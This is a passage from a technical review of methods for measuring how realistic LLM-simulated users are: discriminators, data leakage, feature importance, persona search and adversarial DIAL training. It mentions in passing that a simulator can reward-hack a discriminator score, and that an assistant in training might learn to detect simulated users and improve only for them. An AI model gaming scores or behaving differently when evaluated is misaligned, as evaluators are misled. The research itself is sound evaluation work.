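If conversations are split at random, a discriminator can score well by recognising people from the training set. ConvApparel's participants averaged between four and five conversations each, and Meshi and colleagues don't report whether they kept each participant's conversations together when they held out a fifth of the data. Under a random split, if one of a participant's four conversations is held out, the chance that none of the other three is in the training set is 0.2³, or 0.8%.

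Repeated tasks create the same problem on the simulated side. Zhu and colleagues generated two sessions from each of 1,000 real contexts, which included the user's profile and history. If researchers randomly assigned 80% of sessions like these to training, the training set would contain the other session from the same context for four out of five held-out sessions, perhaps with the same family quarrel in similar words.

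Shared tasks can also lower the discriminator's accuracy. Suppose the training set contains a real conversation about a quarrel, and the held-out set contains the simulated version. A discriminator that has learned to associate that quarrel with the human label will label the simulation human too, which makes the simulator look better than it is. To prevent errors in both directions, researchers should keep everything derived from the same person, context or task intent on the same side of the split.

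### True origin or perceived origin

Researchers know which conversations they generated, so they can label true origin without extra work. *Evaluation of Synthetic Datasets for Conversational Recommender Systems* (Lara and Tiwari, 2022) instead proposes training the discriminator on crowdworkers' judgments. The crowdworkers would read simulated conversations and mark each one as human or simulated. A simulator's realism score would be the share of its conversations that the discriminator marks as human. The method has the practical advantage of needing no human conversations for training, but the paper does not test it.

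A discriminator trained this way predicts what the workers believe. If they take typing errors as a sign of a person, it will rate conversations with errors as more human, and a developer could raise the simulator's score by adding errors whether or not real users make so many. If the workers judge 60% of a simulator's conversations to be human, a discriminator that reproduces their answers perfectly gives the simulator a score of 0.60, even if one trained on true origin could classify every conversation correctly. Perceived origin is the right label for a developer who wants to know whether readers will find the conversations believable, but it can't establish whether simulated and real users differ.

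### ConvApparel's discriminator and its transfer to other simulators

Meshi and colleagues gave an untrained Gemini model a list of supposed signs of a human user, including typos, slang, changes of mind and abrupt endings, and asked it for a one-word verdict. The model's accuracy was close to chance with these instructions and reached 99% only after training on true labels.

Meshi and colleagues took the 92% accuracy of their cruder classifier, which used only words and word pairs, as evidence that the simulators choose different words from people. That is plausible, but the sample inputs in their appendix also contain the recommender's replies and up to a dozen product titles per turn. If the word counts included this text, some of the accuracy may come from it rather than from the users' messages. In the samples, the recommender's lines also have backslashes before quotation marks or apostrophes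 in every simulated dialogue and in none of the human ones, probably because a program saved the two sets differently. This difference may affect only the printed samples, but if the training data had it too, a discriminator could have separated the two sets without using the users' messages.

A second experiment helps us judge how likely this is. Meshi and colleagues trained one discriminator to tell people from the prompted simulator and another to tell people from the fine-tuned simulator, then tested each on both simulators.

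| Simulator in training | Simulator in test | Accuracy | Human conversations labelled human | Simulated conversations labelled simulated | Average human-likeness score of simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | Prompted | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Prompted | Fine-tuned | 0.476 | 0.988 | 0.041 | 0.963 |
| Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Fine-tuned | Prompted | 0.978 | 0.991 | 0.964 | 0.036 |

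The discriminator trained on the prompted simulator labelled nearly all of the fine-tuned simulator's conversations as human. If it had relied on backslashes, it should have detected those conversations too, provided the researchers saved both simulators' output in the same way. This is evidence against a shared formatting quirk being its main cue. The other discriminator worked on both simulators, so it might still have relied on something the simulators shared.

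Meshi and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the fine-tuned simulator having fewer obvious flaws. Suppose, for example, that only message length differs, and that people write about 10 words, the fine-tuned simulator 14 and the prompted simulator 40. A discriminator trained on people and the prompted simulator might put its threshold at 25 words and label the fine-tuned simulator's messages human. One trained on people and the fine-tuned simulator would have to put it near 12, so it would also label the prompted simulator's messages simulated. This depends on both simulators erring in the same direction. If the prompted simulator wrote three-word messages instead, a discriminator with its threshold at 12 would label them human.

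A human-likeness score depends on which simulators the discriminator trained on. The fine-tuned simulator scored 0.963 with one discriminator and 0.000 with the other. The higher score means only that its conversations lack the prompted simulator's flaws. If a developer keeps an old discriminator as a fixed benchmark, scores may rise because a new simulator has different flaws that the discriminator hasn't learned to detect. The discriminator has to train on each new simulator before its score for that simulator means much.

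Gul and colleagues scored each simulator with three discriminators. They trained one on that simulator alone and another on all the simulators in the study. The third was Pangram, which its makers had trained to separate human text from that of AI assistants. The scores are average percentages, and higher means more human:

| Source of the user's messages | Discriminator for that simulator | Discriminator for all simulators | Pangram |
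|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol, prompted | 0.3 | 3.8 | 8.3 |
| UserLM-8B, the simulator of Naous and colleagues | 12.7 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| UserLM-2.0 after fine-tuning only | 25.3 | 50.7 | 50.7 |
| UserLM-2.0, finished | 9.4 | 36.1 | 59.2 |
| Real users | 96.4 | 84.3 | 85.1 |

All three discriminators rank the prompted model last, but they rank the others differently. Pangram rates the finished UserLM-2.0 as the most realistic simulator in the table, while the discriminators trained for each simulator rate it as less realistic than both its earlier version and UserLM-8B. Gul and colleagues count a conversation as natural if any one of the three gives it at least 50%, so only the highest score matters.

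Meshi and colleagues may have trained a fourth ConvApparel simulator. On Google's publications site, their paper's abstract describes a simulator trained "via reinforcement learning with iterative critique" and claims a large gain in realism. The abstract in the conference proceedings doesn't mention this simulator, and their April 2026 blog post about the work compares only the three described above. The abstract on Google's site may come from an earlier draft, and its claim carries little weight without published scores for the fourth simulator.

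### Control comparisons

Control comparisons can reveal many of these problems, because researchers know in advance what a sound discriminator should score on them. Li and colleagues proposed four:

| Conversations to separate | Correct accuracy | Likely meaning of a different result |
|---|---|---|
| Human from human | 50% | The two sets differ in some way other than their source, or the split leaks |
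| Generated from generated, same model | 50% | The generation runs differed in settings, length limits or file format |
| Human from random utterances put together | 100% | The discriminator can't recognise nonsense |
| Human from human with each reply replaced by the line that followed it | 100% | The discriminator can't tell whether a reply fits |

Researchers can also use the human comparison to test for leakage between training and held-out data. They divide the participants into two groups and label one group's conversations "real" and the other's "simulated". A discriminator that recognises individuals will score above 50% if they split the data at random by conversation, but it should fall to chance if they keep all of each participant's conversations in the same set.

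Meshi and colleagues compared two sets of 300 human conversations on eleven behaviour statistics, such as length and number of questions, but didn't test whether the discriminator could tell the two sets apart. Only one statistic differed at the 5% level, about what chance would produce. Ordinary variation between samples of people is therefore unlikely to explain why the simulators behave differently. The comparison can't show whether leakage or formatting contributed to the discriminator's 99% result.

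Li and colleagues combined their four controls into one number, the evaluator reliability error, which is the average distance between a discriminator's accuracy and the correct accuracy. A discriminator that guesses has an error of 0.25, because its accuracy is correct on the first two controls and off by 0.5 on the other two. The worst of the four discriminators they tested used only single words and was barely more reliable than guessing, with an error of 0.232. The best combined word features with those of a neural network and had an error of 0.152.

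For their main results, Li and colleagues used a neural network with an error of 0.193. If it was at chance on the first two controls, as it should have been, it mislabelled an average of 39% of the dialogues in the other two. Yet it identified replies from most text generators with an accuracy of at least 90%. It seems to have been much better at recognising generated wording than at noticing that a human sentence didn't fit the conversation.

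This weakness could produce a false pass. Most of the generators chose highly probable replies, but one picked each word at random according to the model's probabilities. The discriminator's accuracy against that generator fell to 63%, apparently a big improvement in realism, although the generator's replies were sometimes irrelevant or ungrammatical. Li and colleagues exposed the problem with a further control, in which a discriminator had to separate generated replies from human replies taken at random from elsewhere. Its accuracy was 68% for this generator and between 88% and 95% for the others. This generator's replies were hard to tell from real ones partly because they were also hard to tell from unrelated human replies. For a user simulator, the equivalent control would use messages from other people's conversations.

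Researchers also need to know how the same judge scores real users, because a simulator has to match that score. In the *PersonaForge* study, annotators judged 72% of the simulator's transcripts and 75% of the real ones to be human. Each group contained 16 transcripts, so the gap of three percentage points corresponds to about half a transcript, far too little to show that the annotators could tell the simulator from people.

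## The features that separate simulated from real users

If a discriminator passes its controls and still separates simulated users from real ones, researchers need to know which differences it relies on, because only some of them could change how an assistant performs in a test.

### Surface cues and behavioural cues

A surface cue is a difference in wording, length or formatting that distinguishes simulated users from real ones without any difference in what they do. A behavioural cue is a difference in what the user does, such as when they object, repeat themselves, disclose a fact or leave. A cue is a surface cue if an editor could remove it by rewording the simulated user's messages without changing what any message asks, reveals, accepts or refuses.

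A difference in message length can come from wording or behaviour. In *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026), which covers simulated shop and airline customers, the default simulator averaged 54.6 words per turn and people averaged 9.2. If the extra words are padding, the editor can cut them. If they include the order number, the reason for the return and the preferred refund, the difference is in behaviour, because the simulated customer has disclosed in one message what a person might reveal over several.

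Simulated users can also behave differently from real ones even when their utterances are similar in length. *Interactive Visual Gym* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with 45 people in a cooking simulation where an assistant watches and gives advice. Similarity was 0.89 for utterance length, but only 0.05 for how often they spoke and 0.05 for how responsive they were. The simulated users spoke much more often, perhaps because the software kept prompting the model to reconsider whether to speak.

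Typing errors seem to be a clear surface cue, and judges notice when they are missing. *TRACER* breaks down why simulated users came across as non-human, and a lack of typos, filler words and unfinished sentences applied in 93.8% to 98.8% of cases for the Gemini and Doubao models. Our editor could add most of these. But a typo in an order number can send the assistant to the wrong order, and the user then has to notice and correct the mistake. That exchange is behaviour, and adding it to a finished transcript would also require rewriting the assistant's replies.

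Simulated users are also more polite. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that simulated and human users of AI agents wrote about as many words per turn, but simulated users included markers such as "please" or "thank you" in 39.2% of turns, compared with 19.9% for humans. An editor can delete "please", but thanking an agent that has just made a mistake is harder to dismiss as a difference in wording, because it signals acceptance. *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) reports that real customers were often confrontational when a service failed, while simulated ones stayed polite and controlled.

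A discriminator could detect a simulated user who never gives up just by counting turns, even if every message is believable. The difference is still behavioural, because rewording the messages would not make the user leave. It also affects test results, since an assistant that needs nine attempts to solve a problem gets credit for solving it. Naous and colleagues tested whether simulators ended conversations where real users had, using the F1 score, which penalises both missed and premature endings. Prompted GPT-4o scored 1.4 out of 100, and their fine-tuned simulator, UserLM-8B, scored 63.5.

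### Nineteen features and a random forest

Most discriminators in the earlier sections were neural networks that took the text itself as input, so it is hard to tell which features they rely on. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* instead reduces each conversation to 19 numbers, computed by counting words and matching phrases in the user's turns. The numbers fall into four groups taken from *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), which compared simulated and real customers.

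| Group | Features |
|---|---|
| Communication style (8) | Words per turn; share of very short turns; variation in turn length; polite words; formal words; brief acknowledgments such as "got it"; repetition; phrases that belong to the agent, such as "how may I help" |
| Information disclosure (3) | Length of the opening message; identifiers, such as order numbers, per turn; share of identifiers in the first turn |
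| Clarification behaviour (5) | Hesitant words; definite words; objections such as "I already told you"; requests for explanation; questions in general |
| Error reaction (3) | Emotional words; accusations; abrupt changes of approach |

The paper calls this list a behavioural fingerprint, but many of the 19 features describe wording, and others use wording to approximate behaviour. A customer who rejects an offer with just "no" may not register as objecting. None of the features records when the user leaves.

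The classifier is a random forest, a collection of decision trees (200 here) that vote on the label. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the user averages more than 20 words per turn. The researchers trained a separate forest for each combination of domain and simulator model, then tested it on conversations about tasks absent from its training data.

| Model playing the customer | Retail: AUC | Retail: accuracy | Airline: AUC | Airline: accuracy |
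|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.000 | 98.8% | 0.998 | 97.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.975 | 96.2% | 0.940 | 92.4% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.982 | 98.1% | 0.990 | 97.5% |

The test sets were small and unbalanced. Retail had 120 human conversations and 40 tasks, so with one simulated conversation per task, labeling every conversation "human" would be right 75% of the time. On the same assumption, airlines would have only 80 conversations and the same 75% baseline. The AUC figures, which don't depend on this balance, are also close to the maximum.

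For the DeepSeek simulator in retail, the paper gives importance scores for the ten most useful of 19 features, whose scores add up to 1 across all 19. The share of very short turns scored 0.257, words per turn 0.240 and variation in turn length 0.165. Politeness (0.089) and acknowledgments (0.084) came next. Four measures of length, the top three and the length of the opening message (0.034), account for about 70% of the total.

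The paper concludes that communication style and pacing dominate, but pacing in the sense of how users spread information over a conversation contributed little. The share of identifiers in the first turn scored 0.024, and identifiers per turn scored 0.016. No error-reaction feature reached the top ten. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* found a similar difference in length, as 1.0% of GPT-4o's turns were short compared with 15.3% of people's, but it also found that simulated customers made fewer accusations and changed strategy more often than people did.

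### Evolving personas to raise the score

The researchers then tried to raise the forest's human-likeness score without retraining the simulator. They wrote a program that produces several personas for each task and turns each one into instructions for the simulator's prompt. A persona may change how the customer communicates but not what they want. The program started with four traits: terse, sceptical, frustrated and ambiguous.

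A language model edited this program for up to 70 rounds. Each edited version generated personas for five training tasks, and the simulator played them against a fixed agent. One part of the version's score was the forest's average probability of "human". The other part was coverage, which measured how closely the personas' 19-number profiles matched the spread of real users' profiles. Coverage fell if real users had no persona nearby, or if a persona lay far from every real user. Another model read some of the best and worst conversations and suggested improvements for the next edit.

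As the search evolved the instructions, they became more specific than the original traits. Some were about behaviour, such as leaving order numbers out of the opening message or answering only one of the agent's requests at a time. Others were about surface style, such as writing in lowercase and using shorthand.

The next table also gives an alignment score, which compares the average feature values of simulated and real users. A score of 100 means a perfect match.

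| Conversations and simulator model | Human-likeness: default | Human-likeness: evolved | Human-likeness: real users | Alignment: default | Alignment: evolved | Alignment: real users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail, Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.107 | 0.784 | 0.953 | 35.1 | 76.5 | 87.8 |
| Retail and airline, DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.123 | 0.570 | 0.958 | 57.1 | 74.5 | 93.4 |
| Programming, GPT-5.4 mini | 0.307 | 0.825 | 0.929 | 41.8 | 60.2 | 75.9 |
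| WildChat, Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.073 | 0.990 | 0.989 | 37.3 | 49.7 | 81.4 |

On WildChat, the forest rated the evolved users just as human as the real ones, yet alignment rose only from 37.3 to 49.7. Alignment fell from 62.9 to 56.4 for disclosure and from 36.7 to 35.2 for clarification behaviour, where real users scored 86.0. Neither the forest nor the ConvApparel discriminator that missed the fine-tuned simulator had been trained on the kind of simulated user it was scoring. The researchers foresaw this risk and added coverage to the score to limit it.

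All these measures use the same 19 features, so they can't independently confirm the improvement. A blinded test with people provides better evidence. After quality checks, the test included judgments from 16 annotators on the user's side of 87 retail conversations. They labelled evolved users as human 80.4% of the time, real users 80.0% and default simulated users 46.5%. The forest's scores correlated with these judgments at 0.49, so they only partly agreed. For the same simulator model in retail, the forest still gave evolved users an average score of 0.657, compared with 0.956 for real users.

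The researchers also fine-tuned two versions of a customer-service agent, one on conversations with the default simulator and the other on a mixture that included evolved users. In 239 live chats with 36 people who didn't know which version they had, the agent trained on the mixture completed 36.4% of tasks and the other completed 29.5%, a relative difference that the paper reports as "+23%". If the chats are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the difference is about −5 to +19 percentage points, so this comparison alone doesn't establish an improvement. Unwanted actions were less frequent with the mixture-trained agent (10.2% versus 18.6%), but the interval for that difference also just includes zero. The researchers also compared the agents within tasks and found that the odds of success were about twice as high for the mixture-trained agent, which is more encouraging.

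In a final check, the researchers replaced the 19 features with sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The human-likeness score rose from 0.01 to 0.70 after a new search, so the method doesn't depend on the original feature list. But the embeddings separated real users from every simulator so sharply that the researchers had to drop the half of the coverage measure that penalises personas unlike any real user.

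### Behaviours that simulators miss or invent

Mehri and colleagues tried to compare behaviour without relying on wording. They took 5,000 WildChat conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing, extracted each user's goal, and had 24 simulators pursue the same goals. Twenty-two were prompted models, and two, including UserLM-8B, were trained to simulate people.

For each conversation, a language model described the user's behaviour under six headings: how they made requests, how they responded to the assistant, what background they gave, their communication style, and the function of each message according to two standard labelling schemes. The researchers instructed it to leave out task-specific terms, so it would write "the target artifact" rather than name a Python script. A second model converted the descriptions into embeddings. The researchers grouped these into 500 clusters of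 similar behaviour and compared how often real and simulated users fell into each.

The clusters made sense to people. Given three descriptions, two from the same cluster, 15 annotators picked the odd one out 86.7% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. As a baseline, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between two sets of real users with similar goals was 0.028 for coding and 0.020 for writing. The divergence between real users and the closest simulator was 0.246 for coding (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and 0.411 for writing (UserLM-8B, which was trained on WildChat).

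Mehri and colleagues then trained a linear classifier for each simulator on 5,000 real and 5,000 simulated embeddings. This simple method multiplies each number in an embedding by a weight, adds up the results, and checks whether the total exceeds a threshold. Accuracy on held-out conversations ranged from 90.92% for the most realistic simulator to 99.63% for the least realistic, even though the classifiers worked from descriptions that leave out most of the original wording.

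The simulators may not account for all of this difference. The real users had talked to ChatGPT and the simulated ones to a Qwen model, and Mehri and colleagues acknowledge that this may have changed how users behaved. Communication style was also one of the six headings, so the descriptions could still mention politeness or brevity. The simulators were fairly close to people in their requests and the background they gave, but differed more in style and in the functions of their messages.

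To find out which behaviours differed, the researchers sorted the clusters by their ratio of real to simulated conversations and extracted the most distinctive terms from the descriptions. For Gemini 3.1 Pro on coding:

| | Typical behaviours |
|---|---|
| Well captured | Asking for alternatives, rejecting proposed solutions, pointing out errors |
| Missed | Terse messages, purely transactional exchanges, authoritative orders |
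| Invented | Excessive enthusiasm and gratitude, frequent greetings and farewells |

So this simulator could disagree with an assistant, but it was friendlier and wordier than people when it did. Many simulators also resembled one another, with a divergence below 0.10 in 30% of pairs. Mixing conversations from different simulators sometimes lowered the divergence from real users. For coding, alternating at random between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 lowered it to 0.226, which was still about eight times the baseline for real users.

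### Eight dimensions of realism

*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* introduces realsim, a framework that measures eight dimensions separately. Two concern the function of messages (the user's intent and their feedback to the assistant), and three concern the user (emotion, personal information disclosed, and knowledge of the subject). The other three are length, language (readability and vocabulary) and errors. The researchers applied realsim to about 1,000 real conversations in 16 domains and to seven simulators, which were UserLM-8B and three prompted models, each run with two kinds of persona.

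| Measure | Real users | UserLM-8B | Six prompted simulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words per conversation | 150 | 90 | 309 to 2,102 |
| Grammar checker's error rate | 9.2 | 10.8 | 2.0 to 9.9 |
| Variety of vocabulary | 59 | 21 | 112 to 153 |
| Distance from real users in intent | – | 9.9 | 14.7 to 29.6 |
| Distance in feedback | – | 6.7 | 25.4 to 45.4 |
| Distance in emotion | – | 3.0 | 2.1 to 18.8 |
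| Distance in personal information | – | 22.7 | 49.6 to 91.5 |

The distances are total variation distances, multiplied by 100. Personal information shows the largest gap. Prompted simulators often invented relationships, past activities and future plans, and detailed personas made this worse. Replacing "a human user" with a persona that fitted the task, such as an adult with newly diagnosed diabetes, raised GPT-5.2's distance from 58.0 to 91.5 and made it write about three times as many words. A simulator given details such as a family or a job tends to use them, even though a real patient who wants advice may never mention them.

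Simulated users also gave much more positive feedback than real users. *PRISM-X* (2026) found the same when it rated how readily users agreed with and validated the assistant on a ten-point scale. Simulated users averaged 3.41 and real users 1.18, with 90% of real users at the minimum of 1.

Simulated and real users can differ in intent even when the task is the same. In conversations about job applications, simulated users based on GPT-4o-mini tended to ask how to improve a résumé, while real users asked the assistant to write or edit one. An assistant could give good advice but write poorly, so a test with these simulated users would measure the wrong skill.

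UserLM-8B was closer to people on most measures, but not all of this reflects what it learned. The researchers followed its developers' advice to reject any message shorter than 3 or longer than 25 words, which limits length directly. Its training data also came from WildChat, one of the two sources of the real conversations. It used fewer words and a less varied vocabulary than people, while the prompted models used more words and a more varied one. Averages can also hide differences. GPT-5.2 with a generic persona had nearly the human error rate, but the number of errors per conversation was distributed differently.

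### Whether better assistants make worse simulators

Naous and colleagues argue that prompted simulators behave this way because they are assistants, and that "better assistants yield worse simulators". Given a task intent, the assistant version of Llama with 8 billion parameters had a perplexity of 36.29 on PRISM users' messages, while the version with 1 billion had 20.80, so the larger model predicted users less well. Fine-tuning both on user messages lowered perplexity to 27.25 and 18.45, but the larger model still did worse. When they instead fine-tuned base models, which had not been through assistant training, perplexity was lower and the larger model did better.

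The clearest behavioural evidence comes from a test of whether a simulator stays in the user's role. The simulated user asks a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replies that it isn't sure and asks the user for the answer. A person who needed to ask would not know it, so a simulator that stays in role should not answer. GPT-4o-mini avoided answering in 80% of conversations, GPT-4o in only 39%, the smaller Llama in 78%, the larger Llama in 63%, and UserLM-8B in 94%.

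The other tests don't support such a strong claim. According to the paper's text, the larger model won one of the six tests in the Llama family and two in the GPT-4o family. The paper's table shows three wins in each family, which makes both comparisons a draw. Naous and colleagues are more cautious in their discussion than in their abstract, writing that stronger assistants are not necessarily better simulators.

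Mehri and colleagues' newer results partly contradict this. Two of the most capable assistants, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were among the closest to real users, and GPT-5.4 was closer than its smaller versions. In the Llama family, though, an 8-billion-parameter model beat one with 70 billion. A preliminary experiment on writing held model size fixed and found that a base version of Qwen3.5-4B was closer to real users than the same model after assistant training. Assistant training may therefore make models less like real users, while greater ability may partly compensate by helping them follow instructions to act like a user.

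*Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) provides evidence that a model's role affects its style. The researchers steered a model's internal activations along a role direction while it played the user. As they increased the steering strength from 0 to 0.3, people's average rating of its communication style rose from 2.23 to 3.77. In another test, one language model reconstructed 998 real WildChat messages and another judged how user-like each version was. The real messages scored higher in 63.2% of pairs and lower in 11.8%, with the largest gap in the pacing of information.

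### Finding what a classifier uses

The random forest's importance scores measure Gini impurity, which describes how mixed a group of conversations is. If a share p of the group is human, the impurity is

1 − p² − (1 − p)²

A balanced group has an impurity of 0.50. Suppose a tree splits it by the restatement cue from earlier, which appears in 70% of simulated and 30% of human turns. Each half is then 70% one source and 30% the other, with an impurity of 0.42, so splitting on the cue lowers impurity by 0.08. The forest adds up these reductions for each feature, giving more weight to splits that involve more conversations, and rescales the totals so they sum to 1.

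The method can underrate features that carry overlapping information. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* reports that the distributions of formal language in people and the default simulator overlap by only 5%. This is a total variation distance of 0.95, so formality alone could identify the source up to 97.5% of the time. Yet its importance score was 0.041. The overlap and the importance score may describe different simulator models, but a correlation between length and formality could also explain the low score, because a tree that has already split on length would gain little from splitting on formality.

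Another common measure is permutation importance. Researchers shuffle one feature's values among the held-out conversations and record how far accuracy falls. This works with any classifier, but it too can make two features seem unimportant when they carry the same information, because the classifier can use one when the other is shuffled.

Removing a feature and retraining shows whether a classifier can succeed without it. If accuracy stays at 98% after researchers remove every measure of length, length isn't necessary for telling the sources apart, even if the original classifier relied on it. The embedding experiment was an extreme version of this test, with all 19 features removed, and a new classifier still reached an AUC of 0.99.

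When a classifier reads raw text, researchers can't delete a feature such as length, but they can equalise it by choosing real and simulated conversations with the same distribution of lengths. This is difficult when the two groups differ greatly. In *Beyond Cooperative Simulators*, the distributions of words per turn for people and the default simulator overlapped by 16%, so exact matching would keep at most 16% of each set if the sets were the same size. The remaining sample would be unusually talkative people and unusually terse simulated users. Equalising length may also equalise disclosure, since people who write more tend to reveal more.

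Researchers can test whether a cue is enough by itself by giving the classifier only that cue, such as message lengths, the opening message, or the user's replies to the assistant's mistakes. The crude ConvApparel classifier, which used only words and word pairs, is one example of restricted input, and a classifier trained on Mehri and colleagues' descriptions under a single heading is another. If a classifier scores 90% with message lengths alone, length is sufficient for that accuracy, but a classifier given the full text may not use length.

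A restricted input may not capture behaviour, so this needs a separate check. When Mehri and colleagues clustered embeddings of the users' raw messages instead of behaviour descriptions, every simulator looked close to real users. They attribute this to shared vocabulary and subject matter, since both groups had the same goals. In *Beyond Cooperative Simulators*, however, a classifier trained on averaged message embeddings separated the sources almost perfectly. Clustering probably grouped the messages by topic, while a trained classifier could find a smaller difference that clustering missed. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) advises against using semantic embeddings as input for this kind of classifier.

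### Importance to the classifier and to the assistant

An importance score measures how useful a feature is for identifying the source, and calculating it doesn't involve the assistant. In the earlier example, the two spaces at the end of every simulated message could have an importance near 1 without changing any of the assistant's replies.

A feature can also strongly affect the assistant's performance while barely helping the classifier. Suppose that 4% of real customers give a wrong order number and later correct it, while simulated customers never do. If this were the only difference, the best classifier would be right just 52% of the time. If message length also differed greatly, the feature's importance to the classifier would be close to zero. But if the assistant fails all of these customers and 2% of the others, its real failure rate is about 6%, while its failure rate in simulation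 would be 2%.

To find out whether a feature affects the assistant's performance, researchers have to change it and rerun the conversations. For example, they could vary only politeness, keep the tasks, simulator and assistant the same, and compare how often the assistant succeeds. *Lost in Simulation* tried something similar by telling simulated users to limit their politeness. This changed how well the results matched those with real people, and it reduced the gap for some of the groups with the worst match. Such an instruction might also make simulated users terser or less forthcoming, so researchers need to check that nothing else changed before attributing the effect to politeness.

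How much a feature matters can also depend on whether developers are testing the assistant or training it. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* warns that an assistant in training might learn to recognise simulated users and improve only for them. In that case even two trailing spaces could matter, because the assistant could use them to determine when to apply what it had learned.

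## Training simulators against a discriminator

Developers can also use a discriminator's score to train the simulator. The persona search in the last section used a classifier's score only to choose better prompts, whereas adversarial training changes the simulator's parameters. The simulator generates conversations, the discriminator scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. A new discriminator then learns to detect the improved simulator. This process can remove faults that no researcher has thought to list, but it also reinforces any behavior that raises the score without making the simulated user more realistic, which is called reward hacking.

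### Why text made adversarial training unstable

The procedure comes from the generative adversarial network, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. They trained a generator, which produces data, and a discriminator D, which estimates the probability that an item is real, on the same quantity:

average of log D(real item) + average of log [1 − D(generated item)]

Training the discriminator raises this quantity and training the generator lowers it. In theory, training ends when generated items have the same distribution as real ones.

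An image generator learns from the discriminator's gradient. Pixel values are numbers, so the gradient gives the slight change to each one that would raise the discriminator's score, and training can adjust the generator's parameters accordingly. Text can't be changed slightly in this way, because the generator picks each token from a fixed list, and no token lies one per cent of the way from "please" to "now". The discriminator can still score the finished sentence, but the score doesn't indicate which changes would raise it.

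In 2017, Li and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a generator against a discriminator, rewarding each reply with the discriminator's probability that a human wrote it. A single reward covered the whole reply, so if "Hi, I should be most grateful for a refund" got a low score, training made "Hi" less likely along with "most grateful". They therefore also scored partial replies. Training was unstable because when the generator deteriorated for a while, the discriminator gave all its replies low scores, which contained no information about what a good reply would look like. To stabilize training, they also had the generator learn from human replies, which received full reward.

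*Building a Conversational User Simulator*, a dissertation, applied an adversarial network to user simulation. Its simulator produced dialogue acts, which are labels such as "request the address", instead of sentences. On direct measures such as the F-score, it did worse than a simulator with ordinary maximum-likelihood training, which learns to predict the recorded next act. Yet dialogue systems trained with the adversarial simulator performed better when evaluated on several other simulators, though they weren't evaluated with people. One possible reason is that the recorded act is only one of several reasonable choices, so a more varied simulator can get a lower F-score and still train a system better.

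### DIAL's training loop

Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Failure-Sensitive User Simulation in Mental Health Dialogue Optimization*, replaced continuous reinforcement learning with separate rounds of preference training. They call the method DIAL, for direct iterative adversarial learning. Most of them work for Slingshot AI, and they developed it on conversations with the company's mental-health chatbot, Ash. It works as follows:

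1. They fine-tune Llama-3.3-70B on up to 160,000 real sessions. The model learns to write the user's next message from the conversation so far, a user profile and summaries of earlier sessions.
2. The simulator generates new sessions.
3. A smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, learns to tell these from real sessions. After every user message, this discriminator estimates the probability that the session is real, using only the messages up to that point.
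4. Each simulated message receives a reward equal to the change it caused in the discriminator's estimate.
5. At the messages with the highest and lowest rewards, the simulator writes eight alternatives. The discriminator scores these, and a high-scoring and a low-scoring alternative form a pair. The researchers keep the pair only if the better message has a positive reward and the worse one a negative reward.
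6. The simulator trains on the pairs, so that the better message in each becomes more probable relative to the worse one.
7. The loop returns to step 2 with a new discriminator, trained only on the latest simulator's sessions.

They ran three rounds. The discriminator needs the earlier messages because faults such as an odd change of topic appear only in sequence.

The reward in step 4 is a difference in log-odds. If p_t is the estimated probability that the session is real after message t, then

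r_t = log [p_t / (1 − p_t)] − log [p_{t−1} / (1 − p_{t−1})]

Suppose a message lowers the estimate from 0.6 to 0.4. The log-odds go from 0.41 to −0.41, so the reward is about −0.81. A drop from 0.95 to 0.75 is the same size in probability, but the reward is about −1.85 because log-odds change faster near certainty.

The rewards in a session add up to the overall change in log-odds because the intermediate values cancel, so the method divides the session's score among its messages without double counting. If the estimate starts at 0.5 and moves to 0.6, 0.4 and 0.7, the three rewards are 0.41, −0.81 and 1.25. Their sum is 0.85, the log-odds of 0.7. But DIAL compares alternative messages at the same point in a conversation by their immediate rewards, so a message gets no credit or blame for what it leads to later.

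The training in step 6 is direct preference optimisation, or DPO. For a preferred message u_c and a rejected message u_r, it minimises

−log σ( β [ log π(u_c)/π_ref(u_c) − log π(u_r)/π_ref(u_r) ] )

Here π is the probability that the new simulator gives to a message, π_ref is the probability that the previous simulator gives to it, and σ(x) is 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The loss falls as the preferred message gains probability relative to the rejected one. A smaller value of the constant β allows training to change the simulator more from its previous version.

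### How a correction can overshoot

With an ideal discriminator, and chatbots that respond alike to real and simulated users, the reward for a message is log(P/Q). P is the probability that a person would write that message at that point, and Q is the probability that the simulator would. DPO derives from a method that maximises the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the old simulator. The exact solution to that problem is

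new Q ∝ old Q × e^(r/β)

If β is 1, this gives P, so one round would produce a perfect simulator. If β is smaller, the correction goes too far. In the restatement example, 70% of simulated turns and 30% of human turns begin by restating the assistant's last message. With β at ½, the new simulator restates in only 7% of turns. The next discriminator would then give a turn that begins with a restatement a 0.80 probability of coming from a real user, and the next round would make the simulator restate more often.

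DIAL's pairs record which message scored higher but not by how much, so the right stopping point is harder to find. Zhu and colleagues filter the pairs partly to prevent over-correction. They report that their diversity measures did not improve steadily from round to round, and they take this as a reason for careful tuning.

### How hard DIAL's simulators were to detect

Zhu and colleagues describe the discriminator as going from near-perfect detection to near-random performance. Results for two of the adversarially trained simulators match "near-random" only at the first turn:

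| Discriminator accuracy | Turn 1 | Turn 5 | Turn 10 | Turn 25 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One simulator | 52.8% | 70.3% | 79.5% | 87.4% | 76.5% |
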